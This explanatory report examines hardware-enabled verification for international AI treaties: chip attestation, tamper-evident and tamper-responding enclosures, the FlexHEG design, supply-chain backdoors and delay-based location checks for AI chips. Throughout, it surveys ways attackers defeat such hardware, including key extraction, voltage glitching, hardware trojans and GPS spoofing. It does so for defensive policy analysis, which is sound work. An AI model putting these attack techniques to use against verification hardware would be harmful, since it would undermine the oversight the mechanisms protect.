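# Hardware-enabled verification as a signpost of whether AI treaties are feasible

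## Why an AI treaty might depend on chip hardware, and how to track that dependence

Hardware-enabled verification is a proposed way for governments to check whether other governments are keeping an agreement about AI. The evidence would come from the chips that train and run AI models, or from devices attached to those chips, so that nobody has to take the owner's word. No AI treaty relies on such hardware today, but several proposed treaties would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven would send inspectors into data centres, seven would keep a registry of chip locations, and four would have the chips themselves produce evidence of what they compute.

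### Why the proposals focus on chips

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them round the world, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for training and running large AI models. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Frontier developers need them in bulk, in some cases more than 100,000 H100s, but few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

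Public records already make it possible to trace most frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, which counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It is harder to find the buildings that house the chips. Epoch has matched only 15% of the stock to particular facilities, though it searched only for large ones.

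The case for watching chips weakens as AI becomes cheaper to train. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that the same advances also help whoever owns the most chips, so an agreement need only govern the most advanced models at any given time, and the leaders can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. This argument suits a treaty about who is ahead better than one about a fixed danger. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous if it runs on fewer chips, and the defence would have to be in place beforehand.

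Even a complete registry would not show what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which distinguishes reactor fuel from weapons material. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no such physical trace, because permitted and forbidden computations run on the same machines. Electricity use gives a rough clue, because a large working cluster draws a lot of power for a long time. But according to Ansari, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model.

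Inspectors could in principle read everything, including the code, the training data and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), but a government that allowed this would be handing over the model itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and treats it as the central political challenge for some agreements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that this much openness could transfer technology between rivals and so speed up their race.

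Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to AI chips that report on or limit how or where people use the chips. They are attractive because they can verify compliance while disclosing little. For example, a chip might confirm that a training run stayed under an agreed size and reveal nothing else about it.

### How a chip proves something to an outsider

The verifier is the side that checks compliance with an agreement, and the inspected party, sometimes called the prover, is the side whose chips it checks. In a mutual treaty, each state plays both roles.

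Their basic tool is attestation: a signed statement by a device, made with a secret key held inside it, about its identity or the software it runs. The key sits in the root of trust, a small part of the chip on which all its attestations depend. On the H100, Nvidia fuses the keys onto the chip during manufacture. Each secret key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but nobody can use to make one. The maker issues a certificate for the public key, a signed declaration that it belongs to a genuine chip. In simplified form, an attestation then runs like this:

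1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip. Because the number is new, the owner cannot replay an old answer.
2. While starting up, the chip has already computed a short fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Any alteration to the firmware would change the fingerprint.
3. The chip joins the challenge to the fingerprint and signs the pair with its secret key.
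4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's own public key. Last, it compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that something holding that chip's key answered after the challenge went out and reported approved firmware, but not whether the key is still inside the chip. The *Summary* of research on treaty verification by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, warns that chipmakers have not designed current security to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. An attacker who did so could use an ordinary computer to sign false statements that pass all four steps. Whoever controls the chipmaker's own signing key can also certify chips that do not exist. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain research company Flashbots,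 counts as many as ten parties that may gain access to a chip before it reaches the buyer, during steps such as packaging and testing.

A fingerprint of the firmware does not show what work the chip is doing, so designers turn to the trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor meant to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside. The two sides could agree on a measuring program, run it in the isolated area, and have the chip attest to both the program and its result. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives as examples the amount of computation in a training run and the dataset used. The verifier would get the result without seeing the model. This assumes that the isolation holds against an owner with physical access to the machine.

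### Checking exports and checking a treaty

Export control may well be the first use of such features. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, smugglers get around the restrictions, and CNAS singled out enforcement of these rules as an especially promising near-term application. One state writes the rules, its own companies design the chips, and its officials want to know where the chips went. These officials only need a useful lead. If a chip sold to a firm in one country responds from another, or stops responding, they can question the buyer and block the next order. A mechanism that catches only some smugglers can therefore still be worthwhile. Foreign governments don't need to trust the hardware either, as Aarne and Petrie note, although their trust would help sales.

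Most of this changes between rival states, where each may own its chips and open them in its own laboratories with no time limit. Aarne and Petrie name the participating states as the primary attackers. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, assumes that the inspected government is colluding with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier is a similar alliance hoping to steal weights and code through the verification equipment. Under those assumptions, neither side can trust verification done by the other's chips. Cankaya argues that each state should distrust every digital processor it did not fabricate and assemble at home, even after inspection, and thinks it unlikely that rivals will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

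Mistakes also do more harm under a treaty. A verifier who takes a malfunction for cheating may cause the agreement to collapse, whereas an export officer who follows a false lead only wastes some time. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't reveal its cause, which may be a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, software that misjudged an unusual case, or fraud. If verifiers excuse every such failure, cheaters can blame malfunctions. Treaty hardware therefore needs a known rate of innocent failures, and the parties need to agree in advance on how to investigate doubtful ones.

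A chip feature that American officials trust to expose smuggling into China may be useless for verifying a treaty if China refuses to install chips that have it.

### Three adversaries

How strong the hardware must be depends on who is attacking it. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of attacker, which correspond roughly to a company, a smuggler and a state.

A company trying to avoid licence costs or reporting duties works mostly through software, by altering firmware or disguising one kind of computation as another. Defences that already exist on high-end AI chips can in principle stop it. MIRI adds that domestic companies tend to be less willing than a hostile state to break the law. A smuggler, meaning a well-resourced private group in a country that leaves it alone, can use equipment on open sale to recover a key from tiny variations in a chip's power consumption, or to jolt the voltage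 as the chip checks a licence. A state has laboratories that can strip a chip's packaging, probe its wiring and rewrite its circuits with a focused ion beam. It can also plant a hidden flaw in an entire production run by corrupting the design or the factory.

Treaty-grade hardware is secure enough to rely on against a state that owns the chips and can take them apart. It has to meet this standard because states are the parties to a treaty, and a state can both order its companies to cooperate and lend its laboratories to anyone. CNAS reported in 2024 that vendors do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

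Does treaty-grade then mean unbreakable? Ansari thinks not, and proposes the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which it is enough that tampering leaves evidence for an inspector to find. Opening chips one at a time is slow and expensive even for a state, so an attack on thousands of them would be hard to carry out. Cankaya borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for deterring an adversary who wants to stay hidden:

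*p* × *C* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the loss from getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating. The hardware has to make *p* high enough to deter cheating, but *p* need not reach 1.

The chance that random checks catch a cheater depends on how many chips the cheater must corrupt. If inspectors examine a fraction *s* of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one of *n* corrupted devices is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie calculate that a factory testing one device in a thousand has a 63% chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 corrupted devices. For a single corrupted device, the chance is 0.1%. Examiners must also recognise the tampering in any corrupted device they pick.

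Random inspections are more likely to catch a cheater who has tampered with many chips. According to Aarne and Petrie, a cheater would need many compromised chips to train a forbidden model, a few to put an existing model to a forbidden use, and perhaps only one to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Tamper-evident chips with random inspections are therefore a fair defence for limits on large training runs but a poor one for the secrecy of model weights, which would require hardware much closer to unbreakable.

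### Treating the hardware as an assumption in a plan

A government that plans a treaty around treaty-grade hardware is relying on engineering that nobody has finished. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for handling this kind of uncertainty in plans. It did so for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from trends was no longer a sensible guide. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the procedure, in which the planner starts from an existing plan, lists its assumptions, and asks which of them could fail.

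James Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the vocabulary with the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. The assumption that the weather will be fine is both. A signpost is an observable event, chosen in advance, that gives evidence that an assumption is holding or failing, such as a forecast of rain that morning. A shaping action helps an assumption come true. The couple can't shape the weather, but they can phone to reserve a table. A hedging action is a step taken now so that the plan survives if an assumption fails. If their car is unreliable, taking it to the garage is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

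Dewar and colleagues say that signposts must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. Both conditions are hard to meet with security hardware. A vendor's announcement of a "secure" chip means little unless the vendor specifies which attackers the chip is secure against. And a state that has learned to extract keys from a rival's chips, or from its own, has a strong reason to keep that secret, so a lack of reported breaks is weak evidence that the chips are secure.

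The assumption to watch for AI treaties is that hardware will let rivals verify limits on AI computing without revealing more secrets than they will accept. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Much of that effort would go into verification hardware, so treaties with such rules depend on this assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if monitoring leaves doubt, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility and inspectors can confirm that the machines stay off. A treaty that halts computing therefore depends far less on chip hardware than one that bans some work and permits the rest.

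The assumption is vulnerable because, as Ansari found, the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. One possible shaping action is the public prize CNAS proposed for finding flaws in the security features of existing chips. Cankaya's design, which does not require mutually trusted chips, is one available hedge.

### Four stages between an idea and a treaty

This assumption is too broad to track with one signpost. A mechanism must pass through four stages before rival states can base an agreement on it, and there is separate evidence for and against it passing each one.

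| Stage | Evidence that a mechanism has reached it | Evidence of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | A physical device does the job on real AI chips without slowing them unacceptably | Only designs and simulations exist |
| Survival of independent attack | Outside specialists with the device in their hands fail to defeat it, or cannot do so without leaving traces | Someone extracts a key or forges a report, and the maker cannot repair the flaw |
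| Acceptance by a rival state | A government that does not control the maker installs the device and relies on its reports | The government bans the device, or trusts only hardware made at home |
| Coverage of the installed base | Nearly all AI chips in service carry the mechanism, or inspectors can account for the rest | Large stocks of older chips stay outside the system |

Progress at one stage is a poor guide to the next because each stage tests something different. A demonstration shows that a device works for cooperative users, but attackers look for conditions its designers left out. Intel sold its SGX trusted execution environment as a finished product, and Ansari lists a series of later attacks on it, some of which induced faults in the processor.

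If a device survives such attacks, that shows only that those particular testers found no way in. The rival state also worries that the maker left one on purpose. Aarne and Petrie recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They expect that some states may accept even FlexHEG, a proposal to seal each AI chip together with a processor that checks its work against agreed rules, only if those states helped design it from the beginning. A government might therefore prefer a weaker device that its own engineers helped build over a stronger one from abroad, regardless of test results.

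Even after acceptance, the millions of AI chips now in service would lack the new mechanism when the treaty took effect. Aarne and Petrie propose a census and continued oversight of these chips, and hope that manufacturers could recall and refit some of them.

The stages do not always come in order. CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already contained many of the features that such schemes require, so a mechanism can be in wide use before anyone has tested it against a state or asked a rival to rely on it. An export law that made location reports compulsory would have a similar effect. Progress through the stages can also be reversed. Nobody can redesign a chip that is already installed, so a mechanism loses coverage as well as security if someone later finds a flaw in the silicon.

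## Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures

An attestation is worth little if the chip's owner can open the chip and copy the signing key. Technicians routinely open AI servers to swap parts, so proposals for treaty verification add a secure enclosure, a housing designed on the assumption that the owner is the attacker. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responding enclosure erases keys or disables the device inside during the attack.

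### What an enclosure protects, and how

Besides the device key, an enclosure has to protect the processor that checks the chip's work, because anyone who alters that processor can make it approve forbidden computations. The links between chips also need protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that an owner could add a hidden bridge between two supposedly separate clusters and run them as one.

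The simplest defence is a seal that is hard to copy. Harack and colleagues mention glitter in adhesive, which sets in a random pattern. Inspectors can photograph the pattern when they apply the seal and compare it with a new photograph on each later visit. Such a seal is cheap and needs no power, but it reveals tampering only when somebody inspects it, and people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals. Petrie and Aarne still think seals are useful, because it would be hard to defeat them on a large share of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing.

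Electronic enclosures can detect an attack as it happens. A fine conductor zigzags through the walls, and a circuit inside continuously measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts the conductor. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in supply voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps the system running if the owner cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne propose spreading several independent sensors around the enclosure, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker gains little by disabling one.

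Radio can also detect tampering with a whole machine. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) explains that two antennas inside the case exchange a signal, which even a needle less than a millimetre thick disturbs. Engineers can fit the antennas to existing machines and reset the system after a legitimate repair. Petrie and Aarne caution that the radio prototype they know of has been tested only against metal probes.

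An enclosure can also work without a battery if the device derives its secret key from the enclosure's walls. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a key from small manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. Here, the circuit measures the electrical properties of the mesh in the walls and computes the key from them. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements and therefore the key, so the device can no longer sign attestations or decrypt its data. However, computing the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in closer to milliseconds. The key also travels along ordinary wires whenever the device uses it, and a probe might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the mesh.

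The right response to a tamper alarm depends on which commitment the hardware is meant to verify. If the commitment concerns past use, evidence of tampering is enough, because the verifier can discount the device's reports and demand an explanation. Erasing the cryptographic keys after tampering also protects the model's secrets. Petrie and Aarne propose that each device send frequent signals that all is well, and that inspectors investigate any device that misses one.

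If a treaty restricts how a chip may be used in future, for instance by barring it from oversized training runs, evidence of tampering will not stop a government that has openly left the treaty, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone reaches the controls. Capacitors can do this by releasing a destructive surge into the circuits, and engineers could add them to existing boards. Antifuses are tiny links inside the chip that a high voltage closes permanently. Closing thousands or millions of them would stop the chip from working, but designers must include them from the start. With either method, a false alarm destroys expensive hardware, whereas a false alarm from a tamper-evident enclosure requires only an inspection.

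### From bank modules to AI servers

For decades, banks and governments have kept their most valuable cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are small dedicated computers with enclosures of this kind. Entrust's *Physical Security*, part of the manual for its modules, describes a model whose circuits sit in epoxy inside a sealed case. An attack would leave visible marks on the epoxy, but the case hides them, so inspectors have to rely on the outer seal.

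The American standard FIPS 140 grades the physical defences of such modules. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top grade, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protection works because the field relies partly on secrecy. A rival state that wanted to examine the design would find this secrecy hard to accept. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They could not estimate the cost per device, which determines whether a state could defeat the enclosures on thousands of chips.

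AI servers are much harder to seal than security modules, partly because they produce so much heat. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the 72 AI chips in one rack could produce 86 kilowatts. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooling plate is inside too, air or liquid must cross the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the box, with a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam. A liquid-cooled server could keep its coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass the heat to a second loop at the wall.

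Power and data cables also cross the enclosure wall, and information can leak along them. According to Harack and colleagues, measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when the chip is using a trusted execution environment.

Repair may be the most awkward difference, because somebody has to break the seal whenever a part needs replacing. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. At that overall rate, a server with eight chips would have an interruption about every eight months, and a rack with 72 chips would have more than one a month, though many interruptions don't require a new part.

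### The FlexHEG design

An early version of FlexHEG, the proposal to seal an AI chip together with a checking processor, appeared in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, and the British research funder ARIA commissioned the three-part series that followed in 2025. The version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust has four parts:

- **The AI chip** does the computing. The design treats it as a black box, so the verifier has little need to trust its inner workings or see its blueprints.
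- **The guarantee processor** checks the chip's work against the agreed rules and signs the result. It can be small and simple, and its designers can publish the plans without giving away an AI chipmaker's secrets.
- **The interlock** sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip.
- **The secure enclosure** surrounds the other three. Petrie and Aarne keep it separate from the guarantee processor so that different parties can design and make them.

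Data arrives from the network encrypted. The interlock decrypts it inside the enclosure, holds it briefly in a buffer where the guarantee processor can read it, and then passes it to the AI chip. Results return by the same route, and the interlock encrypts them before they leave the enclosure. Because there is no other way in, the owner cannot give the chip work that bypasses the interlock, and the guarantee processor can block a job that breaks the rules.

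Large training runs use many chips, so the enclosures also have to exchange keys. The operator first declares which devices will communicate. Each guarantee processor then generates a random session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the approved recipients and sends it to them. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. However, an attacker who breaks into one enclosure obtains the session keys of every device that sends data to it, and can read or forge their messages. If senders occasionally signed with their private keys, forgery would be harder, but the attacker could still read the traffic.

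The closer the interlock sits to the AI chip, the more traffic it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's NVLink, and 128 over the link towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the memory traffic would take computation equal to about 11% of the chip's capacity, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the network link.

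This is one reason they favour building the interlock into the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Outside engineers could replace this card without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers. But the card can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. The 72 chips in one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks communicate with each other over NVLink, so the interlock would miss those exchanges. The card can also read the chip's memory directly, though a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify what it reads. The verifier must therefore accept that risk, treat the whole rack as a single unit, or find a way to secure NVLink.

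Petrie and Aarne aimed for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. They thought engineers could adapt existing tamper-evident methods to AI servers in one to three years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work. Designing an open guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years, and the software that describes and checks the chips' work would need at least as much research as the enclosure. They estimated the whole programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fitted existing servers easily, deployment could follow in two to four years.

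Building the mechanism into AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to change their leading designs, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They give no date for a tamper-responding enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state. They would make it a separate project if a promising approach emerged, and they note that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether it is possible. The part that might be ready early can therefore help verify past use, but it cannot force a state to keep its promises after leaving a treaty.

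### How much to put behind one seal

The enclosure can surround anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. The table compares four enclosure sizes for a site with 100,000 AI chips.

| Enclosure around | Seals to inspect | Repair | Retrofit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 100,000 | Other chips stay sealed when one fails | Hard, because the wall must fit the chip and its cooling | Design work for each type of chip |
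| A server of eight chips | 12,500 | Opening the server exposes eight chips | Easier if the server has standard dimensions | Sealed cooling and cable openings |
| A rack of 72 chips | About 1,400 | Needs frequent openings, or spare chips inside | Easier still with a standard rack | Spare capacity or inspectors' visits |
| The whole data centre | One perimeter, with many entrances and cables | Technicians work inside under observation | Easiest, since most sites already have guards and cameras | Continuous monitoring |

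Few of these costs have a published figure. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1–2% rise in total costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if political leaders strongly backed the scheme.

Larger enclosures leave fewer seals to inspect, but they make random checks less effective. Suppose a cheater needs 7,200 chips for a secret training run and inspectors examine one enclosure in every hundred. If each chip has its own enclosure, the cheater has to break 7,200 seals, and the inspectors are almost certain to pick at least one. If the chips are enclosed in racks of 72, the cheater breaks only 100 seals and the chance of detection falls to 63%, even if the inspectors recognise every broken seal they see. If a single enclosure surrounds the whole data centre, there is nothing to sample, so inspectors have to watch its perimeter all the time.

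Harack and colleagues see promise in an intermediate unit, the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together to train or run a model. A gateway machine could monitor what enters and leaves each pod, and a few feet of empty space around the pod would make stray signals harder to pick up from outside. They would have an inspector present whenever technicians open a pod, but say someone still needs to work out how much this would slow the operator down.

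They also propose sealed data centres in shipping containers for armed forces that want to keep their locations secret. Both sides would inspect the container in a shared facility. Its owner could then move it anywhere while the verifier monitored its seals remotely. The idea is speculative. A verifier might locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse, or even a small earthquake, and timing when the container's sensors registered it. If a part failed, the owner would also have to either return the container to the facility or permanently lose capacity.

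*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation to the building at larger civilian sites. Chips and network cards can already attest to their identity and firmware. Aarne would combine these reports with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify, so that a regulator or a foreign government could check both the machines and the rooms around them. Operators would have a commercial reason to install such a system, since it would also reassure their customers. But the protocols for linking the parts still need work, and Aarne points out that governments cannot mandate verifiability or write it into an agreement until precise standards exist.

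Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about establishing what equipment a building contains, because arms inspectors have long experience of checking sites and monitoring their entrances. Cameras, microphones and radar could reveal tampering without revealing what the chips compute. Inspectors would do most of their work at the beginning and return for repairs, random checks or visits demanded by the verifier. Proving that the building contains no hidden transmitter is harder, since communications equipment keeps getting smaller.

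MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* addresses this problem with cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections inside a guarded site. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster. The design tolerates a possible leak of a few kilobits a second. At 8 kilobits a second, copying a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek V3, would take about 21 years at one byte per parameter. But a 256-bit secret key would leak in a thirtieth of a second, so the design protects large models far better than it protects keys. The paper's estimates come from three weeks of research and need testing in a real data centre.

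### Trusting what is inside

An enclosure that protects a key also protects any hidden backdoor, because opening it to look would break the seal. The inspected state may fear that the guarantee processor will leak its secrets, or that a rival can trigger the circuits that disable its chips. The verifier may fear that engineers from the inspected state have left a way to switch off the checks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state has to establish both that a chip from a source it distrusts matches its claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor.

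Publishing a design lets engineers from any country search it for flaws, as they can with the open-source roots of trust OpenTitan and Caliptra. But a root of trust is only a small part of a system whose AI chip remains proprietary. Publication also does not show whether the factory followed the design, who generated the secret keys, whether anybody kept copies, or whether the designer can still sign new firmware that the devices will accept. To address the firmware problem, Petrie and Aarne would have each device reject any update that lacks signatures from an agreed number of parties.

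A laboratory can check the factory's work by picking finished chips at random, stripping them layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design files. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes inspection methods ranging from harmless imaging of every device to this destructive analysis of a small sample. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether the destructive method is feasible for the most advanced chips, which have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. They know of no harmless method that can image such a chip, nor of any way to prove that two chips are identical.

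Finding no tampering in a sample of chips is therefore only statistical evidence about the chips that stay in service. A small sample would probably miss a single altered device that could read all the unencrypted data in a pod.

Electrical tests could cover every chip without destroying any. However, *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that genuine chips differ from one another and change with age, and that good reference measurements can be difficult or expensive to obtain. *ChipletQuake* (2025) proposes using one chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with others, to sense changes in its neighbours. This method can look for malicious circuits even while they are dormant, but the verifier has to store trusted readings beforehand. If someone added a malicious circuit at the factory, those readings may already include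 its effects.

Simpler chips are easier to check. Harack and colleagues say that laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with larger features. This is a reason to build the guarantee processor from older technology and leave the AI chip outside the part that both sides must trust. Speed is the drawback of older technology, because an interlock has to keep up with the traffic of a modern AI chip. Harack and colleagues expect simple, inspectable circuits to lose the most performance in AI chips and the network hardware that connects them.

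Petrie and Aarne suggest two other ways to limit the damage from a backdoor. One is to use FPGAs, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure makes irregularities easier to spot, and the user can vary the configuration so that many backdoors planted in advance no longer work. The other is to install guarantee processors from several manufacturers, run the same task on each and compare the outputs. This would expose a processor that produces a wrong output, but not one that produces the correct output and leaks the data it reads. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that each added processor is another part that someone could use to sabotage the chip.

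Rival states could also jointly monitor the manufacture of the chips. Leading chipmakers would resist because their lead depends partly on trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect the chipmakers' home governments to see the exposure of those secrets as an economic and even a military risk. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examined the available protections from design through fabrication and found that none was sufficient alone. It proposes several layers of checks carried out by neutral third parties, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most harm.

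Even after joint manufacture, neither side could safely take the chips away for private tests, because whoever had them last could alter them. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a shared facility where engineers from both sides test the hardware together. Even joint testing would not show that each side understood everything it had approved. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design an enclosure might steer the design towards a weakness to one particular laser attack, and the other side's experts might miss the weakness.

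### What anyone has built

By December 2026 researchers and companies had tested several of the necessary parts, but nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete enclosure around a working AI server. The most direct attempt is by TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post for the company, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. TamperSec does not appear to have published supporting results, such as which chips it has enclosed, whether they ran under load and which outsiders examined the enclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists the company's work among the proposed solutions, but the paper's own design avoids processors that both sides would have to trust.

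The closest demonstration of a protected server is a 2022 experiment in which Staat and colleagues used radio to monitor an entire 19-inch server under real-world conditions. It showed that the method could detect tampering, but the server was not a sealed AI machine, and follow-up work in 2025 was still addressing open problems with the approach. For tamper response, in the security conference talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, Mehmet (2025) reported physically destroying an older Nvidia GPU, the P100, but without an integrated tamper sensor or a finished enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail, but it tests the checking equipment, not the enclosure.

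Commercial work has advanced further on the links between chips. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This should help against someone tapping the cables inside a rack, which an interlock on the network card would not detect. But the protection depends on Nvidia's own chips, so it offers little to a state that distrusts Nvidia or the American government.

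Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a dedicated, publicly backed programme to develop verification hardware in the open. For the enclosure, such a programme would still have to reach at least four milestones that nobody appears to have reached in public:

- An enclosure protects a current AI server that runs at full power for months, with few false alarms.
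- Technicians replace a failed part while inspectors from a rival state watch, check the new part and reseal the enclosure.
- Outside specialists with the enclosure in their own laboratory fail to open it without leaving traces.
- Laboratories in two rival states take apart randomly chosen guarantee processors and agree that they match the published design.

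## Proving where a chip is

A secure enclosure can keep a signing key inside a device, but it doesn't stop anyone from moving the device across a border. Export officials want to know whether a chip sold to a firm in Malaysia has ended up in China. Treaty verifiers want to know whether a chip has left its declared site, because it may be doing undeclared work elsewhere.

Satellite navigation is a poor way to prove where a chip is. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre and that researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. A chip could also infer its position from nearby wifi or its internet address, but one researcher fooled such a system for less than $120. Both methods rely on signals that the chip's owner can interfere with. IAPS therefore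 favours delay-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

### Timing a signed reply

The method adds a clock to ordinary attestation:

1. A landmark, meaning a server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh challenge and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
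4. From the time elapsed, the landmark calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The calculation is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The verifier divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance. If a landmark in Singapore receives the signed reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. Beijing is about 4,500 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

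An AI chip usually can't handle network traffic by itself. In a later design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's main processor passes on the chip's signed messages but can't sign any itself. The time the two processors take counts as travel time, which makes the circle larger. Network congestion does too, so each landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and uses the fastest reply.

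### Which speed to assume

Real traffic is slower than the formula's upper limit. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km in a millisecond, and cables seldom follow the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. Delays can also be far out of proportion to distance. The average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far.

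A verifier who assumed that signals travel at fibre speed would get smaller circles. The 5-millisecond reply to Singapore would put the chip within 500 km instead of 750. But the owner might use a radio or laser link, which can carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, and a chip 700 km away could then pass as one within 500 km. For security against a state, the verifier therefore has to assume the vacuum speed, which no signal can exceed.

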